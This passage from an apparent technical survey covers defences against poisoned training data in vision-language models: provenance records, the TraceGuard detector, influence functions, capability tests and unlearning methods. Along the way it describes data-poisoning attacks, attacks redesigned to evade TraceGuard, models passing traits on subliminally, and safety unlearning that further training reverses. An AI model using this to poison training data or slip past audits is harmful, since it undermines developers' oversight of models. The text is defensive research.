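Cloud and colleagues distinguish subliminal learning from data poisoning because nobody needs to choose the samples for their effect. Their teacher model did its assigned task and passed on the trait as a by-product. The misleading labels in Zhou and colleagues' second experiment are an example of deliberate poisoning. The researchers, acting as the attacker, decided what the model should treat as true and built the samples to teach it.

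Developers can do more about unintended transfer because they usually know which model produced the data. They can test that model for unwanted traits before using its answers, or switch to another teacher, as the Google DeepMind team did. Starting a new model from fresh parameters should also weaken subliminal learning, though it would not stop the model from imitating habits visible in the answers. This matters to companies such as OpenAI and Google because they train new models partly on the output of older ones.

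These measures protect less against an attacker, who can hide where the samples came from and change them if a filter starts to catch them. Cloud and colleagues warn that an attacker might use subliminal learning deliberately, by manipulating text that developers later collect from the web. Their experiments did not test this, and the evidence that strong transfer needs closely related models suggests it would be hard to do reliably.

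## Auditing datasets and trained models

A dataset audit examines where a dataset came from, what it contains and how its samples relate to each other. A picture of a patch of fur captioned with a meaningless code can pass a filter that checks each sample separately. An audit can reveal that forty other patches have the same code, that all of them came from one website, or that the caption doesn't match those of every similar picture. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that signals which look harmless alone can trigger harmful behaviour in combination, and that defenders can't assume they know whether the problem will be in the images or the text.

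Developers can also audit the finished model. This tests what the model actually learned, but a bad result is expensive because they have already paid for the training.

### Records of where the data came from

Data provenance covers who made each part of a dataset, when it was collected, and who could have altered it since. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the provenance records for an open Swiss model that takes images and audio as well as text. For each new dataset, they checked the original source, the version, the licence and any smaller datasets inside it. They also looked up the origin of individual samples where the records allowed.

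The team often could not check whether a site's owner had opted out of crawling, because the datasets' records were incomplete. Some image datasets kept the address of the page where a picture had appeared, so the team could drop pages whose owners had opted out. Others kept only the address of the server that stored the picture, or just the name of another dataset. In MINT-1T, a web dataset of mixed text and images, removing sites that had opted out discarded about 2% of the data. Keeping only sites whose preferences the team had on file would have discarded about 96%. These checks concerned the wishes of site owners, but a developer who refused every image of uncertain origin for safety reasons could face a similar loss.

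Datasets such as LAION-5B contain links instead of images, so whoever controls an address can replace the picture there after the dataset's makers have checked it. A developer can store a hash of each image at the time of the check and reject later downloads that don't match, though this also rejects images that a website has merely resized.

For AI-generated data, the record should name the model that produced it, since models can pass on traits through data that looks unrelated to those traits. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that such data can carry that model's biases.

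Existing provenance records are often poor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative, which documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. The paper also advises caution about using a model to fill the gaps, because the model may invent an origin. Even a respectable source can supply harmful content. For example, abuse images reached LAION-5B from mainstream social media. Provenance is most useful once a problem has been found some other way, because it shows which other samples came from the same source.

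### Comparing images with their captions

The simplest consistency check uses CLIP to turn an image and its caption into vectors. If the vectors point in very different directions, the caption probably doesn't match the image. A more elaborate check has a VLM answer questions about the image and compares the answers with the caption.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the CLIP and VLM checks on 19 kinds of data poisoning. The CLIP check caught 37% of the poisoned samples on average, ranging from 0% to 100% for individual attacks. It works when a caption plainly contradicts the picture but fails when an attacker has kept the pair plausible. It might also miss an accidental error, such as a poisonous mushroom captioned "edible mushroom", because the caption does describe a mushroom. The VLM check, the published tool VDC, caught 47% of the poisoned samples but also removed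 23% of the harmless ones.

Neither check is likely to catch mislabelled image fragments like those Zhou and colleagues used.

### How TraceGuard finds suspicious groups

Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard to find poisoned samples that look plausible individually. They reason that a few hundred samples among 100,000 can redirect a model only if they push it in the same direction, because pushes in different directions cancel out. The combined effect of a pattern depends on how many poisoned samples share it and how strongly each one pushes the model towards the attacker's goal. An attacker can disguise each sample, but hiding what the samples have in common may also weaken the attack.

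The tool first uses a published version of CLIP to turn every image and text into a vector. It then finds each sample's ten nearest neighbours by image and, separately, by text. This does not require training the model that the developer wants to protect. From the neighbours and the wording, it calculates six features:

- *Image-to-text support* is the average similarity between a sample's text and the texts of its ten nearest images. A low value is suspicious.
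- *Text-to-image support* is the reverse, comparing its image with the images of its ten nearest texts.
- *Neighbour disagreement* measures whether stepping to a sample's image neighbours and then to their text neighbours leads to the same place as taking the two steps in the opposite order.
- *Support gap* measures how much closer a sample is to its neighbours in one medium than in the other.
- *Phrase frequency* is the share of the dataset that contains the sample's most common phrase.
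- *Erasure gain* is the largest rise in image-to-text support that results from deleting one phrase.

For example, a picture of a dog captioned as a cat would have low image-to-text support, because the pictures most like it have captions about dogs.

No single feature exposed every attack, and clean but unusual samples can also have extreme values. TraceGuard therefore converts the values to percentiles and combines them into five rankings. One merges the two support features, one uses neighbour disagreement alone, and one takes each sample's highest percentile on any feature. The fourth combines erasure gain with phrase frequency, and the fifth combines erasure gain with support gap. A sample gets a point for each ranking that places it in the top 10%, so its score ranges from 0 to 5.

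To decide how many samples to remove, TraceGuard chooses the ranking whose top samples agree best with the others and tries cutting it at fixed fractions between 1% and 70%. For each fraction *p*, it calculates the contrast *c*, which is the average score above the cut minus the average below it. Among the cuts with a contrast of at least 1, it picks the one with the highest value of

*p* (*c* − 2).

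If the top 5% had a contrast of 3.5 and the top 10% a contrast of 2.5, the values would be 0.075 and 0.05, and TraceGuard would choose 5%. A larger set scores higher only if its members still stand out clearly from the rest.

TraceGuard searches its provisional set of suspect samples for phrases that recur there but are rare in the whole dataset, then forms an alternative set from every sample containing one of them. If no phrase qualifies, it looks for a sharp drop in a feature's values near the top of a ranking and takes the samples above the drop. It removes the alternative with the highest contrast, or the provisional set if no alternative qualifies. In one test, these steps raised recall from 5% to 100% and cut the false-positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%, because the final set contained the poisoned samples that the provisional set had missed and was much smaller.

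### How well it works

The table gives averages over the 19 attacks, which included attacks on VLM fine-tuning and on models like CLIP. The third method looks for samples in unusually sparse or crowded neighbourhoods.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity of image and caption | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| VDC, a consistency check by a VLM | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| Local density of neighbours | 7.4% | 3.8% |
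| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |

TraceGuard's recall never fell below 90%. When the team trained models on the filtered data, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 cases, though one of the 19 attacks had hardly worked even before filtering. But in one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned samples and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as before. Removing all the poisoned samples in a follow-up test cut the success rate to under 2%.

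Because poisoned samples are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most of the removed samples are harmless. In one test, TraceGuard caught every poisoned sample while removing 5% of the data, and the published rates imply that about 16 of every 17 samples it removed were harmless. It also removed 5% to 10% of the samples in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of a mixture from several sources, so a removal does not prove that anyone tampered with the data.

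TraceGuard's performance depended heavily on the conditions. With a different version of CLIP, recall for one attack fell from 100% to 1%. When the team resampled the data for the same attack, TraceGuard missed every poisoned sample at all four rates the team tried between zero and 5%. The team also tested three attacks redesigned by someone who knew how the tool worked. For two, every version that partly or wholly escaped detection also lost most of its effect. For the third, recall fell below 30%, in one version without weakening the attack.

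None of the 19 attacks used fragmented images, so the results don't show whether TraceGuard would detect the samples that enable visual stitching. It might, because it measures repetition and the fragments are linked by repeated text. But benign web data also repeats captions, and CLIP may recognise little else that fragments of one picture have in common.

A thousand accurate diagrams could together convey hazardous knowledge. TraceGuard would be unlikely to flag them, because each would match its caption and be consistent with neighbouring examples. Finding them would require searching the dataset by subject and then judging what the whole group reveals.

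### Evidence from text, and the gap for images

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned text data survived dataset-level defences even when the defenders knew exactly how the attack worked. They recommend combining provenance with audits of both the whole dataset and the trained model.

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for images, and there is little reason to assume that images would be easier to clean. A photograph contains far more detail than a short text, much of it invisible to people, although a VLM's encoder discards some of that detail, possibly including a hidden signal. TraceGuard's good results came mostly from tests on attacks designed without it in mind. A clean audit of an image dataset is therefore reasonable evidence against known kinds of poisoning but weak evidence against new ones. A VLM's text data needs the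 same scrutiny, since training on text alone can change how the model represents pictures.

### Tracing an output to its training samples

If a trained model does something worrying, a developer will want to know which samples taught it to. The direct method is to remove a sample, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can do this for millions of samples. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training sample *z* and an output *q*, the score is

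∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

*L* is the model's error, and ∇*L* is its gradient, or how the error changes with each parameter. *H* is a matrix that describes how the training error curves around the model's current parameters. If we ignore *H*, the score is high when learning from the sample would move the parameters in a similar direction to making the output more likely. *H* has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so every practical method approximates it.

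Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether these scores pick out the right samples. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact. When only the model trained with those sentences learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether the highest-scoring samples were among those sentences. For the easiest grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten samples were. For facts, the best result was 35%, and a model trained on Wikipedia reached only 26%. Most of that model's top samples for a fact mentioned just one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France.

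The same experiment shows how hard it is to remove a fact by removing sentences. The team deleted every sentence it could find in Wikipedia that mentioned both halves of a fact, as well as sentences that mentioned only one half if that name was fairly rare. The original model had learned about 660 of the well-supported facts. The retrained model lost 261 of these but still chose the right answer for the other 60% or so. The search may have missed some relevant sentences, and a model can sometimes guess an answer from related facts or from how common a name is.

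Influence functions are poorly suited to visual stitching, in which a model acquires a property by combining many samples. They estimate the effect of removing one sample, so if a thousand samples support the same conclusion, each may appear unimportant. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose properties that should depend on specific samples, and they acknowledge that a model may acquire other properties by combining many samples.

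The scores can still provide leads. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used them to look for sentences that support a grammatical rule without containing an example of it. Removing the highest-scoring sentences hurt models more than removing the same number at random. But different methods can give different results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

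Influence scores have worked well for detecting deliberate poisoning of small fine-tuning sets. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) used them to shortlist suspicious samples in the training data of text-summarisation models, then checked the shortlist for signs such as a negative summary of a positive document. Between 85% and 92% of the samples they flagged were poisoned. However, attackers in their main scenario controlled 5% to 20% of the data, a far higher share than anyone is likely to control in a web-scale dataset.

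Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, extended the approach to VLMs. Their method divides a training sample's influence among the model's internal features, each corresponding to certain words and image areas. A developer could learn, for example, that a training picture mattered because of the bottle in it and not the table underneath. Disabling the 256 most influential features changed 38% of one model's answers to questions about pictures, compared with 8% for the 256 most active features. This indicates that the influential features matter to the answers, but it does not confirm that the method found the right training samples. The team leaves stronger checks, which would compare the method's results with retraining, to future work.

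### Testing for what filtering was meant to remove

A developer can also test the trained model directly for the unwanted capability. For a VLM, the tests should cover both naming what a picture shows and answering text-only questions about the same subject. The developer also needs to run them on a comparison model trained on unfiltered data. If that model fails too, the filtered model's failure can't be attributed to the filter.

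A failed test may mean that the model lacks the capability, or only that the test did not bring it out. Researchers call the second case weak elicitation. A model might misinterpret the question, refuse to answer, or give a correct answer in a form that the scoring software rejects. Yao and colleagues were not studying this problem, but they found that one version of Google's Gemma scored 0% on a standard set of questions about pictures without task-specific instructions, 40% with them, and 59% after fine-tuning. An auditor who had run only the first test might have concluded that the model could not answer questions about pictures.

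A test that counts only a model's top answer can miss partial knowledge, so auditors should look at the probabilities of the possible answers where they can, and ask each question in several ways.

Training the model further, as in tests of tamper resistance, is a stronger test. If performance jumps after a few examples that mostly show the format of the task, the model probably already had the knowledge. Steady improvement over a long training run suggests that the model is learning the subject for the first time.

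To better distinguish what a model already knew from what the audit's training taught it, the auditor can train it on some facts and test it on unrelated facts from the same field. The training cannot have taught the model the tested facts directly, so if they are hard to guess, a sharp improvement on them suggests that the model already knew them. The same difficulty in telling the two apart arises when testing whether a model has forgotten something.

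The amount of further training needed to restore a capability also matters in itself. The text and protein experiments showed that a capability can be truly absent and still cost less than $100 to restore. For an open-weight VLM, that cost may matter more than whether the original model passed the test.

### Cost at billions of samples

Li and colleagues timed TraceGuard on up to 592,000 samples. On the largest dataset, the two main stages together took three to four hours. If the time grew in proportion to the dataset, a billion samples would take seven to nine months on the same hardware. It might take less, because the later stage's running time grew more slowly than the dataset, and a large developer could divide the work among many machines. However, nobody has shown that detection remains as accurate at that size. At a false-positive rate of 5.4%, TraceGuard would also remove about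 54 million harmless samples from a billion, far too many for people to check.

Influence functions take more computation because they require a gradient for each training sample. Large models often see most of their data only about once, so scoring all of it could take nearly as much computation as training the model. Sindlinger and colleagues scored a subset of five million sentences. Yao and colleagues found that VLMs with two billion parameters were already close to the limit of what a single GPU could handle. Checking the scores by retraining takes even more computation. It took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*.

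At full scale, developers will probably have to start with checks that need little compute. They can check provenance, match files and count repeated captions across the whole dataset, then run neighbour searches on the sources that look odd. Influence functions make most sense for investigating a particular output, when applied to a shortlist of candidate samples.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can repeat any of these audits on an open dataset. Xu and colleagues list every dataset used for Apertus 1.5, with its version and licence. They also report that they relied mainly on the dataset publishers' own filtering to remove harmful images.

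Most leading developers keep their datasets secret, but one could give an auditor confidential access to a random sample. If the auditor inspected *n* examples and found none harmful, the harmful share of the dataset could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A clean sample of 10,000 would thus be compatible with about 300,000 harmful examples in a dataset of a billion. An auditor who could search the dataset for particular subjects would learn much more.

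Outsiders without any access can sometimes test whether a developer used a particular collection. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) describes how owners can slightly alter their images before release to leave a statistical trace in models trained on them. The evidence is less certain for images already on the web without such marks, and duplicates or later fine-tuning can make it harder still to interpret. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) presents a test for whether a model learned from the output of a specific image generator. These methods could help show that a model was trained on a dataset known to contain harmful material, but they cannot list the rest of its training data.

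Cryptographic proofs might eventually let a developer show which data a training run used without revealing the data, as *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes for fine-tuning. Such a proof could confirm that the developer trained on the filtered dataset rather than the original, but not that the filter had worked.

Auditors can test a model without access to its training data. Thota and Nilizadeh distinguished poisoned summarisation models from clean ones this way, because the poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to small changes in wording that preserved the meaning. It is unknown whether poisoned VLMs show a similar sensitivity. Outsiders can also run capability tests on any model they can use, but they need the developer's permission to fine-tune a closed model. Without fine-tuning, they cannot easily tell whether the model lacks a capability or their questions failed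 to bring it out.

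## Unlearning after training

Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model without full retraining. A developer may want this for a VLM if a tester finds a dangerous capability after training, if the filter missed some samples, or if the knowledge came with an inherited component, such as LLaVA's image encoder or language model.

*Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) defines successful unlearning as producing a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the unwanted samples. Retraining would meet this standard exactly, but it is too expensive to repeat whenever somebody finds a problem, and a developer who inherited a component may not have its training data.

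### The forget set and the retain set

Unlearning usually starts with two sets of examples. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains what it should keep. If *L* is the model's error, the simplest version of the objective is to minimise

λ*L*(retain set) − *L*(forget set).

The minus sign makes training raise the error on the forget set, while the retain term keeps it low on the retain set. The weight λ sets how strongly training favors keeping the rest of the model intact. Without the retain term, training could satisfy the objective by ruining the whole model.

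Developers usually write new questions and answers on the subject for the forget set. They seldom use the original training samples, because the data is unavailable or nobody knows which samples the model learned the subject from.

### Four methods and the parts they change

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make the answers in the forget set less likely. The usual error for an answer with probability *p* is −log *p*, which has no upper limit, so the method can keep changing the parameters long after the answer has become improbable. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent alone to make a VLM forget three celebrities' faces. The model stopped naming those three, but it also stopped naming the seven people it should have remembered. Gradient difference adds a retain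 term to gradient ascent, which applies the formula above directly.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes less hard as it succeeds. Let *r* be the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. NPO multiplies each gradient-ascent step by

2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β),

where β is a setting. With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before. Gradient ascent and NPO can both change any part of a VLM that the developer chooses to train. Many studies train only the language model, or small LoRA additions to it.

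*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes MANU, a neuron-pruning method for VLMs. MANU ranks neurons by how much they matter to the forget set compared with the retain set, then removes the highest-ranked ones and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Circuit breaking, introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), trains a small addition to a language model that redirects the internal representations leading to harmful output, so that the model produces nonsense or a refusal instead. A retain set keeps the representations of harmless requests roughly as they were. A version of Llama 3 that combined this with related techniques produced about a hundred times less harmful output under strong attacks. RMU, the method that Rathi and Radford compared with filtering, is similar but steers the activity at one layer towards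 a random vector. In a VLM, circuit breaking would mainly change how the language model processes a request, whether the request arrived as words or as a picture. Circuit breaking complemented filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, though its effect wore off under further training on harmless data.

### Safety-trained encoders

A developer can also leave the language model alone and retrain the image encoder, as the makers of ShieldCLIP did. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP on 169,000 sets of four items, each with a safe picture, its caption, and an unsafe variant of both. The aim was to make the encoder treat an unsafe picture as if it were a similar safe one. For each unsafe picture, one part of the training minimised

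log (1 + exp(*u* − *s*)),

where *u* is the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the vector of its own unsafe caption, and *s* is its similarity to a safe caption. The value falls as the picture moves away from the unsafe caption and towards the safe one.

SafeCLIP, the earlier encoder that Friedrich and colleagues tried in their image generator, used fixed pairs of unsafe and safe captions, and some pairs were odd. One paired a caption about a gun lying near a child with one about a cake on a table. SafeR-CLIP instead pairs each unsafe caption with the safe one closest in meaning, such as one about a child sitting at a table with food, so the encoder has to change less.

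SafeR-CLIP did less damage to harmless abilities than SafeCLIP but did not prevent it. Across 11 sets of pictures, the original CLIP identified the subject 74.3% of the time without task-specific training, compared with 52.2% for SafeCLIP and 60.2% for SafeR-CLIP. When Yousaf and colleagues put the SafeR-CLIP encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model, the share of unsafe captions for one set of explicit photographs fell from 75.5% to 25.4%. On a set covering more kinds of harm, it fell from 24.2% to 7.7%.

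The same study also tested a CLIP model whose makers had filtered explicit material out of its training data. Given an explicit photograph, this model picked an unsafe caption 87% of the time, compared with 94% for the original CLIP and 11% for SafeR-CLIP. The filtered model and the original CLIP were trained on different datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Even so, the filtered model could clearly recognise most of the kind of material its makers had tried to exclude.

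Safety-training the image encoder is related to unlearning but has a narrower effect. When it works as intended, the VLM may describe a child near a gun as a child near food, a serious failure for anyone using the model to spot danger. It also leaves the language model's knowledge unchanged, and typed questions bypass the image encoder.

### One fact, two ways to ask

A user can ask where a singer was born by giving her name or showing her photograph. Unlearning that works for one form of the question may fail for the other. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a benchmark, UNLINK-VL, to measure this.

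The researchers chose 250 real people, landmarks, films and other subjects that two families of VLM could recognise from both a name and a picture. They took facts about each subject from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote every test question twice, once with the name and once with a picture in its place. They unlearned the facts using either text alone or text with pictures, and kept a separate picture of each subject for testing. Another 20,351 questions, about 500 related subjects, tested whether the models still knew what they were meant to keep.

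The team tried gradient ascent, NPO, training the model to refuse, and training it to prefer false answers. They applied each method both by training all the parameters and by using LoRA. Training all the parameters with NPO caused the most forgetting. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B still answered correctly after that treatment.

| Data used for unlearning | Target facts, asked by name | Target facts, asked with a picture |
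|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Text only | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| Text with pictures | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Text-only unlearning cut accuracy by 41% of its starting value on text questions but by 14% on picture questions, a gap of 27 percentage points. Averaged over all eight combinations of method and training, the gap was 21.2 points for text-only unlearning and 12.2 points for unlearning with pictures. Unlearning with pictures therefore transferred better to text questions than text-only unlearning did to picture questions, and the same pattern held for a 32-billion-parameter model.

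After text-only NPO, accuracy on picture questions fell by 11.6 points for the target facts and by 11.9 points for facts about related subjects, which the model should have kept. The damage on picture questions was therefore general rather than specific to the targets. Unlearning with pictures was more selective on text questions, where accuracy fell by 22.2 points for the target facts and by 12.5 points for the others.

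Forgetting was incomplete even when the training and the test used the same form. The model with the lowest score still answered 45.2% of direct questions about the target facts and 53.8% of the reworded versions.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSE*, looked for an explanation in models' internal representations. A question with a name and the equivalent question with a picture produced different representations, and unlearning with pictures changed the two by different amounts. They also found that unlearning with pictures carried over only partly to text questions, so the advantage in UNLINK-VL does not amount to full transfer. Their method leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction that acts where the model starts to produce its answer, a step common to both kinds of question. During training, it gives more weight to whichever kind the model has forgotten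 less.

### The opposite result for harmful requests

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite pattern in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, a month before UNLINK-VL. They trained three older VLMs (LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS) to stop answering harmful requests. Their training objective lowered the probability of harmful answers, raised the probability of a fixed refusal, and kept the model close to the original on ordinary inputs.

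After unlearning on text, the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.5% of 500 harmful requests presented as images, according to LlamaGuard 4, an automated safety classifier. After unlearning on images, the models received 72 typed requests on 12 topics that the images had covered. LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers fell from 36.1% before unlearning to 13.9% (ten answers), IDEFICS's from 31.9% to 9.7% (seven) and InstructBLIP's from 15.3% to 2.8% (two).

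The near-perfect transfer from text to images did not hold in a more varied test. The test presented harmful requests in 90 images of many styles, and the text-unlearned models gave unsafe answers to between 16.3% and 39.4% of them. Those rates are higher than the ones for typed requests after image unlearning, so which direction transfers better may depend partly on how hard each test was.

LlamaGuard also missed about half of the answers that human raters considered unsafe. For unlearned models, which often complied only partly, it missed 74% of them. The true rates of unsafe answers are therefore probably higher. The raters' judgments did confirm that unlearning reduced the rate of unsafe answers, by about 36 percentage points.

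Balaji and colleagues tested which part of the model to change when unlearning on images. Responses to typed requests changed when they altered only the language model, but not when they altered only the encoder or only the connecting layers. We would expect this, because typed text reaches the language model without going through the image encoder or connecting layers. How tightly a design joins images to text also seemed to matter, since InstructBLIP, which compresses every image into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model, had the fewest failures.

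The team's remedy, CrossInf, uses influence functions to find the parts of the language model where unlearning in one form should most affect the other, and trains only those parts. It reduced unsafe answers to typed requests to 1.4% for LLaVA and to zero for the other two models. But the share of LLaVA's replies without a recognisable refusal rose from 40.3% to 43.1%, which the researchers attribute to garbled, unusable output.

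### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that unlearning material in one form leaves some of it in the other, so a developer needs to test both. They disagree about which direction works better, most likely because they tried to remove different things.

UNLINK-VL targets facts about particular subjects, and its test pictures show those subjects. A model trained on the singer's name has learned nothing new about her face. Balaji and colleagues targeted compliance with harmful requests, and their test images contained written requests. Once the model has read the words, it is dealing with much the same request as before. Their use of refusals is a weaker explanation, because refusal training in UNLINK-VL transferred in the same lopsided way as the other methods.

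Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this reading in *Words Before Pixels*. They converted unsafe requests about images into matching text versions and used different mixtures of the two for unlearning. After training on 1,000 image-text pairs, LLaVA responded to 35% of unsafe requests with a refusal or an irrelevant answer. The figure was 59% after training on 1,000 text versions, and 97.5% after training on 500 pairs and 1,000 text versions together.

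The larger number of examples may explain part of that last result, but not all of it. In another experiment, the team converted to text the half of the examples whose images most strongly influenced training. The figure was 97.6%, compared with about 46% when all the examples were pairs or all were text. However, the model also refused or gave irrelevant answers to 31% of safe requests, up from 11% originally. The researchers think their findings apply best to behaviour that words can express, and that faces, objects and styles may need more training with images.

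By this reasoning, a developer who wants to stop a VLM from giving dangerous instructions should start unlearning with text and then add images. Images should come first, followed by text, if the goal is to remove the model's knowledge of what a particular device looks like or which facts go with a photograph of it. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of target on the same models with the same methods.

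### Hidden knowledge

A low score on the forget set does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-MMUnlearning* that the model may instead have learned to suppress an answer or become worse at everything.

To look for hidden knowledge, Lin and colleagues tested 13 methods on a small VLM with two separate questions about a photograph: who the person was, and whether the person was a particular celebrity. After one variant of NPO, the model failed to name the forgotten people in 99.7% of cases but answered no to the second question in only 15.3%, so it evidently still connected their faces with their names. Some methods that changed only the image encoder did much better. The best, HFRU, scored 99.7% and 96.0% on the same two tests and hardly affected recognition of the other celebrities. Lin and colleagues did not test what the model could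 still say about the forgotten people when given their names in text.

Lin and colleagues also found that related context in the prompt could bring back knowledge that several methods had appeared to remove. Further training on data similar to the forget set also brought it back for most methods, sometimes after very little training. Training on unrelated images did not bring it back, but it damaged what the models were meant to keep. Lin and colleagues conclude that many methods hide knowledge without fully removing it.

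Three faces and one three-billion-parameter model are a narrow basis for ranking the methods. The general finding is easier to trust because it matches the evidence from text, where safeguards added after training usually failed within a few hundred steps. This finding matters most for open-weight VLMs.

### Three faults in earlier evaluations

Chew and colleagues argue that much of the apparent progress in VLM unlearning came from poor tests. In October 2026, they released GEMMU, a benchmark that aims to correct three faults in such tests.

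Many studies tested models on the same examples they had used for unlearning. A model can pass such a test by forgetting particular photographs of Tokyo Tower while still recognising the tower from another angle. GEMMU provides separate examples of each subject for unlearning and testing, for both the forget set and the retain set. The gap between scores on the unlearning examples and the test examples was much larger for questions with pictures than for questions in text, so reusing examples overstates how well unlearning works, particularly in VLMs.

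Most earlier benchmarks also measured how well a method removed invented facts that a model had learned through fine-tuning. Such facts are much easier to erase than those learned in pre-training. When Chew and colleagues applied NPO to both kinds, accuracy on the invented facts collapsed during the first pass through the data, while knowledge of real faces and landmarks declined much more slowly.

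They give a mathematical argument for why removing pre-trained knowledge differs from removing fine-tuned facts. A developer can always remove fine-tuned facts without harming pre-trained knowledge by restoring the parameters from before fine-tuning, but no such earlier version exists for removing pre-trained knowledge. Suppose that unlearning must lower a model's score on the target by γ, and that the score changes by at most *K* for each unit of distance the parameters move. The parameters must then move at least γ/*K*. If every move also reduces other knowledge by an amount that grows with the square of the distance, and this outweighs any small gain from moving in a favourable direction, some loss is unavoidable. The assumption that other knowledge is reduced in this way is close to what the proof should show, and the researchers acknowledge that it is strong.

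The third fault is comparing methods under identical training settings. At one learning rate, RMU clearly beat KL minimisation, a form of gradient ascent that also keeps the model close to its original answers on the retain set. At a rate five times as high, KL minimisation did better. GEMMU therefore tunes the settings for each method separately.

These corrections changed the rankings. MANU had beaten gradient difference on an earlier benchmark, MLLMU-Bench. On GEMMU, which covers 139 real subjects, gradient difference came first of nine methods on one model and second to SCRUB on the other, while MANU came sixth and fifth. Gradient difference and SCRUB are both older, fairly simple methods. Gradient difference also tied for first among ten methods when Chen and colleagues tuned each one, although they used the invented profiles of MLLMU-Bench.

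Chew and colleagues also distinguish between removing a concept and removing its association with a picture. RMU cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with pictures of the target subjects from 88.8% to 2.5%. When the questions gave the subject's name instead, accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. The model retained the knowledge but could no longer connect it to the pictures, so a developer who tested only with pictures would have wrongly concluded that the unlearning had succeeded.

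Gradient difference removed both, but it also greatly reduced performance on subjects the model should have kept. On LLaVA, accuracy on picture questions about those subjects fell from 72.3% to 48.5%. The model scored exactly 0% on multiple-choice text questions about the forgotten subjects. A model that had only lost the knowledge would sometimes guess right, so this one had either learned to avoid the correct option or stopped giving usable answers. Chew and colleagues conclude that no current method solves the problem for real, pre-trained knowledge.

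UNLINK-VL avoids the worst of these faults because it uses real knowledge and separate test images, and chooses a learning rate for each method and model. Its findings are therefore more reliable than most earlier results in the field.

### When there is no clear forget set

Every method so far needs examples of what to forget. A developer may have none if the model pieced together harmful knowledge from many samples that each looked harmless, as in visual stitching or the experiment with distances to Paris. No published study appears to have tested whether unlearning can repair a VLM then, so this assessment relies on reasoning and research on related problems.

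The closest evidence comes from image classifiers trained on manipulated data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), 1% of the training samples were manipulated. Identifying 80% of these and retraining the model without them did not remove the harmful effect. One unlearning method removed the effect of one kind of manipulation with only 10% of the manipulated samples identified, but it failed completely on another kind and reduced the model's overall accuracy.

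*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) explains that retraining fails here because unidentified manipulated samples remain in the retain set. The retain term could make the problem worse, since it keeps the model's error low on those samples.

A developer could try to find the missing samples by working backwards from the model's behaviour. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a way to do this from as little as one affected example, though tracing works poorly when thousands of samples each contribute a little. Even if the developer found every sample, unlearning them would make the model worse at geography, because the samples that revealed Paris were all accurate.

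Alternatively, the developer could target the conclusion instead of the samples by writing questions and answers about the harmful fact, much as Liu and colleagues built their forget set from Wikidata without access to the original training data. The developer would have to know the fact and, if it is hazardous, write it down. This approach also leaves the supporting evidence in the model, which might infer the conclusion again when asked about it in a different way.

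UNLINK-VL gives some reason to worry about this. Some of its questions require two steps, such as identifying where a person was born and then answering a question about that place. After text-only NPO with all parameters, accuracy fell by 35 points on direct text questions about the target facts but by only 17 points on two-step questions. The comparison is loose because these facts came from ordinary pre-training, not from scattered fragments. Still, the model could often reason with a fact that it had become less able to state.

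Unlearning is more likely to work when fragments have taught a model a false judgement, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with misleading labels. If the developer notices the mistake, it can train the model on correct judgements of similar images without finding the original fragments. The Google DeepMind team's results with Gemini also support this approach, since replacing the answers that taught a bad habit worked where deleting them did not. But the developer can correct only a judgement it has thought to test, and an attacker would have chosen one it was unlikely to test.

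## Filters on inputs and outputs during use

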